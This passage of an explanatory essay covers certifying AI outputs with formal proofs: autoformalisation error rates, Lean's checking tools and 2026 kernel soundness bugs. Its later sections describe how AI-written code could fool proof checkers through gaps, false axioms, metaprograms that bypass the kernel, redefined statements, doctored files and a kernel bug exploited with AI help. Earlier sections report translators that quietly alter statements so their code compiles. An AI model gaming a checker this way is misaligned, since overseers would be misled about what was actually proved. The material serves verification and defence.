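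Later work reduced the time and storage that such proofs require. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (2019), which settled a question about filling seven-dimensional space with cubes, used a 224-gigabyte proof, and almost 90% of its 6.18 billion steps turned out to be unnecessary. *Happy Ending* (2024) proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Its verified checker processed the proof as the solver produced it, which added little time and avoided storing large files.

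Unverified programs can also help checkers. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), a fast unverified program first shortens the proof and adds hints for justifying each step. A certified checker then follows the hints and tests the result against the original formula. If the unverified program makes a mistake, the worst outcome is that the checker rejects a good proof. The program may also correct a faulty proof. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* reports that the median time to prepare a proof for the checker falls by more than 84% when solvers supply some of the hints themselves.

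A check is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time. *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (Chen, 2016) reports that some proofs in the 2016 competition were still unverified after 20,000 seconds. Chen's checker verified almost all of the paper's test proofs within that limit.

### Restricting the form of outputs

Many programming languages use rules about a program's text to prevent certain errors in every run. Each expression has a *type*, such as number or text, and a type checker examines the program without running it. For example, it rejects a program that multiplies a number by a piece of text. A language has *type soundness* if no program that passes the type checker ever attempts such an operation. The usual proof shows that each step of a run preserves the types and that a correctly typed program that hasn't finished always has a valid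 next step. Together, these two facts cover runs of any length, much as a soundness theorem in logic covers proofs of any length.

However, the type checker rejects some good programs. Suppose a program squares a whole number, returns 1 if the result is at least 0, and otherwise multiplies the word "five" by 2. No square is negative, so the program never reaches the faulty multiplication. An ordinary type checker still rejects the program because it doesn't take the arithmetic of squares into account. Better type checkers would accept more programs, but by Rice's theorem, any checker for a general-purpose language that always gives an answer and never passes a faulty program must reject some good ones. Programmers tolerate this because they can usually rewrite a rejected program.

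Developers can restrict a language model's output in a similar way. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of possible tokens with different probabilities. In *grammar-constrained generation*, another program removes every token that would break the required format, and the model chooses from the rest. The output will be in the right format unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

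The format doesn't make the output true. If it requires a number followed by "prime" or "composite", it accepts "8053 composite" even though 8053 is prime. A type checker's rules work because they follow what a program's operations do to numbers and text, whereas this grammar has no connection to whether a number is prime. A rule that allowed "composite" only after a number with a known factor other than 1 and itself would exclude the false answer, but applying it would require running a checker during generation.

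More expressive types can guarantee more. In Lean, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and the generator has to supply a proof of it to satisfy the type checker. The restriction on form has therefore become a certificate for each output. Necula notes the same analogy between safety proofs and types. In a later textbook chapter, Necula presents proof-carrying code as easier to adapt to properties beyond type safety.

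### Why nobody can prove a general language model truthful

To prove that a language model's claims are always true, we would need a formal definition of truth for every claim it might make. Tarski's theorem shows that even defining truth for arithmetic requires a richer language than arithmetic itself, and nobody has a formal definition that covers claims about medicine, politics and the weather.

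The truth of such sentences also depends on facts outside the model. "The bridge is open" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday while the model's weights stay the same, so no proof about the weights alone can guarantee that the sentence is true. The theorem would also have to specify when the model is asserting something, because users ask for fiction and for examples of false statements.

Developers can state a narrower theorem, such as that a model multiplies any two six-digit numbers correctly. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof, because it only rules out a method that works for all programs. A model with a limited input length also has only finitely many possible inputs. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token inputs, which is too many to test. A proof would have to use some structure in the model, and training doesn't produce a design that people can read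 and reason about like ordinary code.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes verification as likely to be hard for arbitrary neural networks, but finds that training can produce networks that are easier to verify. The property being verified is *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A robust network can still give a wrong answer, and give the same wrong answer after every small change. Statistical methods can bound how often a model errs, but such a bound doesn't establish that a particular claim is true.

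### Learning to produce certificates

Certifiable machine learning, which Barrett and colleagues summarize in their subtitle as *Learn but verify*, avoids this obstacle. Training is good at finding hard-to-find things such as proofs and strategies, and a separate program can verify them, so nobody needs to prove a theorem about the learned system.

One of them, Henzinger, has argued for using certificates with *controllers*, the programs that steer machines such as robots and aircraft. A neural network that acts as a controller is difficult to verify, but verification becomes easier if a second network learns a certificate at the same time. Suppose a controller has to bring a robot to its charging station. The certificate can be a function that assigns each position a non-negative number, which falls by at least 1 with every step until the robot arrives. If the robot starts at a position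 with the number 40, it must arrive within 40 steps. The verifier only has to prove that a single step from any position outside the station lowers the number by at least 1, so it doesn't have to follow any complete journey.

The two networks rarely satisfy the condition after the first round of training. In the procedure Zikelic (2025) presents, a verifier searches for positions where the condition fails, and the networks train again on these counterexamples. The process succeeds when the verifier proves that none remain. *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) divides the work in the same way to verify existing systems. Neural networks learn certificates from simulated runs, and symbolic reasoning then validates them. Passing a finite number of simulations would not be enough, because the condition has to hold in every state.

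A language model works in much the same way when it writes a Lean proof, reads the error messages and tries again. Researchers have also trained models to prove their answers by responding to a checker's questions. In each case, failed attempts don't weaken the guarantee, but the learner may never succeed. The argument for certifiable machine learning is therefore strongest for problems where certificates exist, the learner is able to find them, and checking them is much easier than finding them.

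### Cost, coverage and trust

| Design | Cost | Coverage | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the generator | A proof for each version, then nothing extra for each output | Every output, but only for the property in the proof | The specification, the proof checker, and the compiler and hardware that run the generator |
| Certificate with each output | Finding and checking a certificate every time, plus one proof if the checker is to be verified | Outputs for which the generator finds a certificate | The formal statement, the checker and the hardware that runs it |
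| Restricted form | One proof about the rules, then a quick automatic test | Every output that fits the form, at the price of excluding some good ones | The rules, the program that enforces them and, for programs, the compiler and hardware |

A proof about the generator is worth the effort for a small program that rarely changes and many people use, such as a checker. If the proof takes as much work as 100,000 individual checks, it saves work only after 100,000 outputs from the same version. A restricted form takes the least work when the property is simple enough to follow from the rules, which is why programmers use type checkers every day.

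Certificates for each output are also useful when the work is only partly successful. If a generator finds certificates for half of its claims, its users have a full guarantee for that half, whereas half a proof about the generator guarantees nothing about its outputs. As AI systems get better at finding proofs, they can certify more claims without changing the checker or how much people have to trust it.

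## Writing the formal statement and testing what it says

A proof checker receives a formal statement and a proof, but not the claim. It therefore can't detect when an AI system has claimed one thing and proved another. Someone has to establish by other means that the formal statement is faithful to the claim, and this has become harder since AI systems began to write the statements as well as the proofs. *Autoformalisation*, the AI translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, produces formal statements faster than experts can read them.

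### A misstated theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if the exponent n is 3 or more. Buzzard's post on Xena contains a formal version that looks right at first glance. In slightly different notation, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The code *compiles*, meaning that Lean can interpret it and every expression in it has a suitable type. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all 0 wouldn't fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A faithful version has to require that a and b are positive.

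If a formal statement misstates a theorem and is false, the error usually comes to light when someone tries to prove it, because a sound checker accepts no proof of it. An AI system could still prove the statement's negation and wrongly report that it had disproved the original theorem. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives the example of the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The faithful version is that some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If a translator puts "for every y" first, the statement becomes "for every y in the set, some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this statement under the name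 of the extreme value theorem.

Library conventions cause subtler errors. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies default values where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. For example, it defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an AI system translated a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses, but the translation doesn't require it. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the translation's conditions without containing the identity. One of the translation's three reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

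### Statements that rest on long definitions

A mathematician who knows Lean can read two lines of code and notice the zero. But a formal statement also depends on the definition of every term in it, and Mathlib doesn't yet define everything mathematicians talk about. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. An error in one of those definitions could change the meaning of the Lean statement.

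The company Axiom has announced a formally verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of these contain the relevant definitions, including those of the *sporadic groups*, which don't belong to any of the list's infinite families. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

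That is good evidence against definitions that omit a group, but poor evidence against definitions that are too broad. If a faulty definition dropped a sporadic group from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. A definition that was too broad would instead make the theorem easier to prove, and an entry that covered every finite simple group would make it trivial.

The mismatch is simpler in about 38 papers from OpenAI's October release, whose Lean code doesn't state the main result. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by the Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), adds that many of the release's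 written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave AI systems 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra, and asked for Lean statements without proofs. Their most elaborate system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and try out its code in Lean, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. The researchers accepted a translation only if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The agent's translations passed for 57.7% of the 227 statements. Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that had compiled but failed, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful. So at least 27% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful.

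Without tools, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. About 95% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations. It had accepted 21% of its own translations made without tools. In a second review, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations to be wrong. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to false or ambiguous textbook statements.

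The clearest of the four errors occurred when Opus had to state a formula for the number of different commutative groups with n elements. Its code should have compared different multiplication rules on the same n elements, but Lean used the standard multiplication every time. The code therefore counted one group for every n, although there are two with four elements.

Four errors are about 1% of the newer models' translations that compiled, but the true figure may be higher. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus reviewed some of its own work, and the same review procedure had missed about one error in six when the researchers compared it with human judgements. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

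*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated 20 whole research papers on mathematical optimization, including the proofs, into Lean. Lean accepted all 20 projects with no gaps in the proofs. Two experts in the field for each paper then compared a total of 494 definitions, theorems and other items with the originals and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21, which Lean had also accepted, were in only seven of the papers, and one paper had six unfaithful items out of 24, so the average is a poor guide to any single paper.

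In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of an autoformaliser's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In a separate set of 384 AI translations labelled by two experts, the rate was 19.4%.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates undergraduates' linear algebra proofs into Lean step by step and reports which steps it can verify. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from sessions with students and found that the system had mistranslated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%).

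### Why the rates differ

The studies used models of different strength, but the feedback a model receives also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with and without error messages from Lean. Without the messages or any other tool, 54 of its 227 translations compiled and 45 passed the test for faithfulness. With the messages, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The messages nearly tripled the number of acceptable translations, but they also increased the number that compiled and failed the test from 9 to 76. A model can get rid of an error message by correcting the translation or by removing the part that caused it, and Lean accepts either change. Translations that took many steps usually failed. With the messages, only 12% of those that took 19 to 24 steps passed, compared with 83% of those that took one or two.

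Paper2Lean has a separate agent that compares each formal statement with the source and sends unfaithful ones back for repair before the system tries to prove them. The proof step can catch other errors, because a misstatement that is false, like the one of Fermat's theorem, can't be proved. But this step also introduces errors when the system adds assumptions to a theorem it has repeatedly failed to prove. The experts allowed an added assumption if the paper as a whole supported it. In one case they rejected, the system had assumed key facts that it should have derived.

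The high rate for students' incorrect steps has another cause. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean won't compile a faithful translation of that step, so the system kept revising its code until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake. Guo and colleagues had told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but the system still made such corrections in 12 cases.

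The rate for incorrect steps matters most to someone using certificates to catch an AI system's false claims. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 claims are false, the translator silently repairs 19 of those, and a prover then proves the 19 repaired statements and all 900 true ones. About 2% of the certified claims would be false, even though every proof is correct. The real figure could be higher or lower, because AI systems may make different mistakes from students. An average error rate measured on correct textbook statements would not reflect this problem.

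### Testing a formal statement

The most direct test is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This works best when the statement is short and Mathlib already contains the definitions, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. But experts make mistakes and disagree. When three people reviewed translations of 59 textbook statements for Zhang and colleagues, each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. In another batch, the majority approved two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong. One omitted the condition a ≤ b, which made the statement false.

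Another test is to have someone else formalise the claim independently, then try to prove each version from the other in Lean. Logical equivalence alone is too weak, because any two theorems imply each other. If B is a theorem, one can prove "if A, then B" by proving B and ignoring A. By that standard, the trivial version of the extreme value theorem is equivalent to the real one. Zhang and colleagues' procedure therefore also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

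Researchers paired 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same textbook statements, making 183 pairs. Lean proved the translations equivalent in 113 pairs, including all 46 with essentially the same code but only 49% of the rest. When Lean fails to prove equivalence, the search for a proof may just have been too short. Even proven equivalence doesn't rule out a shared mistake, since two translators who both forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0 could produce equivalent wrong statements.

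A tester can also work out what the claim should and shouldn't imply, then check whether the same is true of the formal statement. Trying a few small numbers, including 0, exposes the misstated version of Fermat's theorem. Mohammad and Sheikh automated this approach. Their program alters the claim in a typical way, such as by dropping a condition, and asks a language model for consequences that would distinguish the original from the altered version. Lean then has up to 30 seconds to determine whether the formal statement implies each one. One claim was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, but the translation had dropped the word "closed". The function 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 exposed the error, because it is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

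They compared several tests on a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, with each test set to reject no more than about 3% of the faithful translations:

| Test | Unfaithful translations detected | Detected when the error was a wrong type |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement compile? | 11% | 31% |
| Can Lean prove it? | 41% | 18% |
| Back-translation into ordinary language | 59% | 40% |
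| Judgement by a language model | 63% | 42% |
| Consequences and counterexamples | 90% | 66% |

The 90% figure is probably too high, because the researchers created the benchmark's errors by fixed rules and designed the test to look for the same kinds of error. But the test also did well on the 384 real translations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.77 against the experts, compared with 0.81 between the experts themselves and 0.58 for a language model.

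Testing consequences exposes fewer errors than a simple probability model predicts. If each consequence has a probability α of exposing an error, the probability that k independent ones all miss it is (1 − α)^k. For wrong types, Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at about 0.31, so eight consequences should expose about 95% of such errors. The test found only 66%, even with a budget of 32 consequences per statement. The consequences that a language model proposes are evidently not independent, and some errors are not exposed by any of them.

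One of the errors that escaped shows how this happens. The claim was that a group homomorphism (a map that preserves the group's operation) is injective if its kernel is trivial. In other words, the map never sends different elements to the same place if it sends only the neutral element to the neutral element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups but needn't have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers to their sum preserves addition and sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the replacement as a difference of convention that no consequence can reveal, but this counterexample would have exposed the error if the program had tried it.

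*Back-translation* translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that people who can't read Lean can compare it with what they meant. LeanSide does this for every step, using a program that isn't given the student's text and so can't simply repeat it. Students recognised 83% of the mistranslated steps but also wrongly objected to 13% of the faithful ones. Back-translation is itself a translation, however, so someone would have to check its faithfulness too, as *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out. For example, a fluent sentence such as "the inverse of A is in the set" leaves out Mathlib's convention for matrices without an inverse.

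Language models that act as judges are cheap enough to use on every statement. When the two judges in the study of textbook statements both accepted a translation, human reviewers agreed about 96% of the time, but they agreed with only about 80% of the rejections. How useful a rejection is also depends on how good the translator is. Suppose a fraction e of the compiling translations are unfaithful, and the judge accepts a fraction m of these and rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

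e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10%, this share is 79% for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time. This fits the finding that nearly all rejections of the newest models' translations were false alarms. Acceptance becomes more reliable as the translator improves. With the same judge, 4.5% of the first translator's accepted translations are wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the second's.

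These calculations assume that m stays the same, but language models tend to make similar mistakes, so a judge may overlook the errors that a similar translator makes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Jack McCarthy then examined one book, in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

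Checking consequences and searching for counterexamples is a good way to filter many statements before a person reads them. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend their method for this purpose, not as a replacement for experts. For a single important theorem, it makes sense to use all the tests, since the statement needs checking only once, however long the proof is.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their solutions can *blow up*, meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof that they can, along with a Lean formalisation.

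Even a perfect translation into formal language keeps any flaws in the claim's wording. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the prize problem, written in 2000, allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts were interested in blow-up without such a force, and three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved", though he considers the prize problem settled.

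Bastounis and colleagues examined a different question, whether the Lean proof follows the written one. They found two places where it doesn't. The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F that repeats in two directions and an operation N⁻¹ that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ⱼ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order j reaches. The written lemma states that, for some constant C that doesn't depend on F,

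‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The closest theorem in the Lean code has m + 5 instead of m + 4. F can be written as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave for k has a size of at most about |k|^−(m+4). Differentiating m times multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and N⁻¹ multiplies it by up to about |k|, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of |k|^−p over all nonzero k is finite whenever p > 2, so |k|^−3 is enough. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 and so needs one more derivative of F, which makes its lemma weaker than the written one.

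The second mismatch is in an inequality used to show that two solutions must be the same. The written bound uses one measure of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the written bound can't be derived from it in the obvious way. The proofs also differ, because the written one cites a published theorem that the Lean one avoids by using other inequalities.

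A simpler example shows why this happens. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong at x = 0, where the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean rejects faulty arguments, so a system that has to produce code Lean accepts will replace a faulty argument with a sound one if it can.

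None of this casts doubt on the formally proved theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. The disagreement is about which claim the certificate is meant to support. The mismatches are harmless if the claim is that solutions can blow up, because every lemma in the Lean proof was strong enough to prove this. But the Lean proof doesn't certify that the written argument is valid. A mathematician who uses the paper's Lemma 8.6 elsewhere is relying on a statement that the Lean code doesn't prove.

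OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Avigad and colleagues, writing about formalisation in general, have little doubt that the solution is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. That fits what Bastounis and colleagues say about the theorem and supports their complaint that readers can't rely on the paper. The headline of a news report by Reed (2026) refers to an error in the proof. This is misleading, because Hansen says in the report that it is entirely possible that both versions solve the problem.

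### Ambiguities that no program can always resolve

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines a number indirectly. A program lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the textbook's author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

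The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if n exists. The researchers hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate it otherwise. No program can determine in every case whether n exists, at least when k is 9 or more. This follows from work on *Hilbert's tenth problem*, the problem of finding a method to tell whether such equations have solutions.

This would be true even for a program that could somehow tell whether any other program ever stops. Such a program could go through the numbers one by one and determine whether each equation has a solution by checking whether a search for one would stop. If some number n gave an equation with no solution, the program would eventually find it. But if every equation had a solution, the program would run forever without establishing that. Other hidden assumptions are harder still, and the researchers prove there is no limit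 to how hard they can get.

Lean doesn't prevent the mistranslation. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n, so the number the textbook defines doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, therefore, n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the proof that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

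The theorem is correct, but it depends on requiring the translator to decide whether n exists. A translator can instead state the assumption explicitly: "there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solution, and for that n the identity holds". This expresses what the author meant whether or not n exists. If n doesn't exist, the formal statement is false and nobody can prove it. The translator only has to notice the assumption, while the prover has to show that n exists and is allowed to fail. Lean's default values make such assumptions easy to forget, so a reviewer should check, for every function in a formal statement that has a default value, whether the statement guarantees that the default never applies.

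## Checking the proof and the program that checks it

A faithful formal statement still needs a valid proof. Buzzard's post on Xena describes two opposite reactions to AI-written Lean code. Some people think a paper that comes with Lean code must be correct, because that's how Lean works. Others think the code shows very little, because Lean has had bugs and AI systems will cheat. Buzzard finds the truth more subtle than either and suggests asking four questions about any Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

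1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first question needs human judgement, for the reasons in the previous section. Programs can answer the other three, but how thorough they have to be depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt *honest* if its author was trying to produce a valid proof, however many mistakes it contains, and *malicious* if the code is written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if no AI system intends to deceive anyone, because training that rewards a system whenever Lean accepts its code also rewards any trick that gets bad code accepted.

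### Gaps, added axioms and the compiler

Lean shows two blue check marks next to a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. People working on their own proofs seldom need more. But the check marks mean only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, and some of those may be worthless.

One possible fault is a gap. Authors can write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean then treats the statement as if it were proved. The theorem with the placeholder doesn't get check marks, but a later theorem that relies on it does. Another is a false axiom, as in this code:

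```
axiom helper : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8053

theorem composite : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8053 :=
  helper
```

The axiom falsely states that 8053 is composite, and the theorem repeats the claim. Lean accepts both. The command `#print axioms composite` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so the false axiom appears in its output. Placeholders appear in the same list under the name `sorryAx`.

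An ordinary proof should list at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. An author may have a legitimate reason to add another axiom, such as assuming an established result that is too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, warned that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

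The list also shows whether a proof relies on Lean's compiler. The kernel is slow at long calculations, so Lean offers a shortcut called *native evaluation*, which translates the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom. The trusted base then also includes the compiler and every faster replacement that programmers have written by hand for a library function. Independent checkers can't confirm such a result because they don't have access to the compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes the shortcut as generally trustworthy inside a few well-tested tools, but a proof that has to withstand the strictest checks can't use it.

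### Code that interferes with the checking

Compiling Lean code also runs some of it. The code can contain *metaprograms*, which run during compilation. They usually help construct proofs, but they can do anything else a program can. When Buzzard received Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

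A metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. The tool `lean4checker` catches this by running every proof in the compiled files through the kernel again. But it assumes that these files have the right structure, and an attacker could craft one that doesn't.

The third question is still open at this point, because the code may prove something other than what its headline suggests. For example, a file could define its own term `RiemannHypothesis` to mean 1 = 1 and then prove it. It could also change what a familiar symbol stands for. To prevent this, the user of the tool comparator writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file, using only trusted definitions. The tool then works in stages:

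1. It compiles the AI system's code in a sandbox.
2. It exports the raw proof, a file of plain expressions that contains no metaprograms or special notation.
3. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported statement with the challenge and the proof's axioms with a permitted list.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both.

Nothing in the exported file can run, so the submitted code cannot influence the last two stages. According to a copy of comparator's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the tool generally avoids loading Lean's compiled files. Lean copies these files into memory without inspecting them, so a doctored file could corrupt the checker.

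According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the guarantee holds only if the user hasn't already compiled the submitted code elsewhere, since that code might have rewritten the challenge file. The sandbox must also have no holes, and the user must not be running the tool with administrator privileges.

| Check | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks | A gap in the theorem's own proof, and honest bugs in proof-search tools | Gaps or false axioms in other parts of the code |
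| List of axioms | Gaps and added axioms anywhere in the proof | Theorems that never went through the kernel |
| `lean4checker` | Theorems that a metaprogram slipped past the kernel | Doctored files and altered definitions or notation |
| comparator | Altered statements and code that interferes with the checking | A hole in the sandbox or a bug in the kernel |
| Independent checkers | A bug in only one of the checkers | A bug they share, or separate bugs that one proof exploits together |

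The latest version of the Lean Language Reference recommends using comparator to check any proof that might be malicious, which by its definition includes every unreviewed AI proof. Few of OpenAI's October papers had gone through all these checks when Buzzard wrote his post in November, though he had no reason to think the rest would fail.

None of the checks in the table answers the first question. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small site, but autoformalisation has the same problem.

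### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

For years, Lean users found very few bugs that could make the kernel accept a false theorem. That changed in 2026, which Breitner attributes to AI models becoming very good at finding bugs.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the two ran in the same process. A hostile metaprogram in the kernel's process could already cheat in cruder ways. The flaw didn't affect comparator, which runs the two in separate processes.

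The next bug was more serious. The *Collatz conjecture* is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

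*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what had gone wrong. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to construct their values. A family tree, for instance, can consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is *nested*, because the type it defines appears inside another type, the list. For nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Types can also have parameters, such as "numbers" in "list of numbers". If a type had a parameter that was not used to construct its values, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and so never checked it. Putting a nonsensical expression there was enough to derive a contradiction.

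Ordinary Lean code can't reach this bug, because the part of Lean that translates code into raw expressions checks the parameter first. A metaprogram can bypass that part and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura rejected this. The kernel's safety would then depend on another program to block bad input, and an attacker could bypass that program anyway by writing the compiled files directly.

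nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug and didn't verify the type name in one kind of expression. The disproof used an expression of exactly that kind in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and Bailey's checker had received a fix a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

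Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could defeat comparator and urges users to update nanoda as well as Lean. Until then, someone who followed the official advice with a slightly outdated nanoda could have concluded that the Collatz conjecture was false.

### The bug hunt and the string bug

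Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists the resulting fixes together with the two from July. It describes five of them as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible soundness problem. Only two of the five soundness problems, including the Collatz bug, could get past comparator, and an up-to-date version of nanoda catches both.

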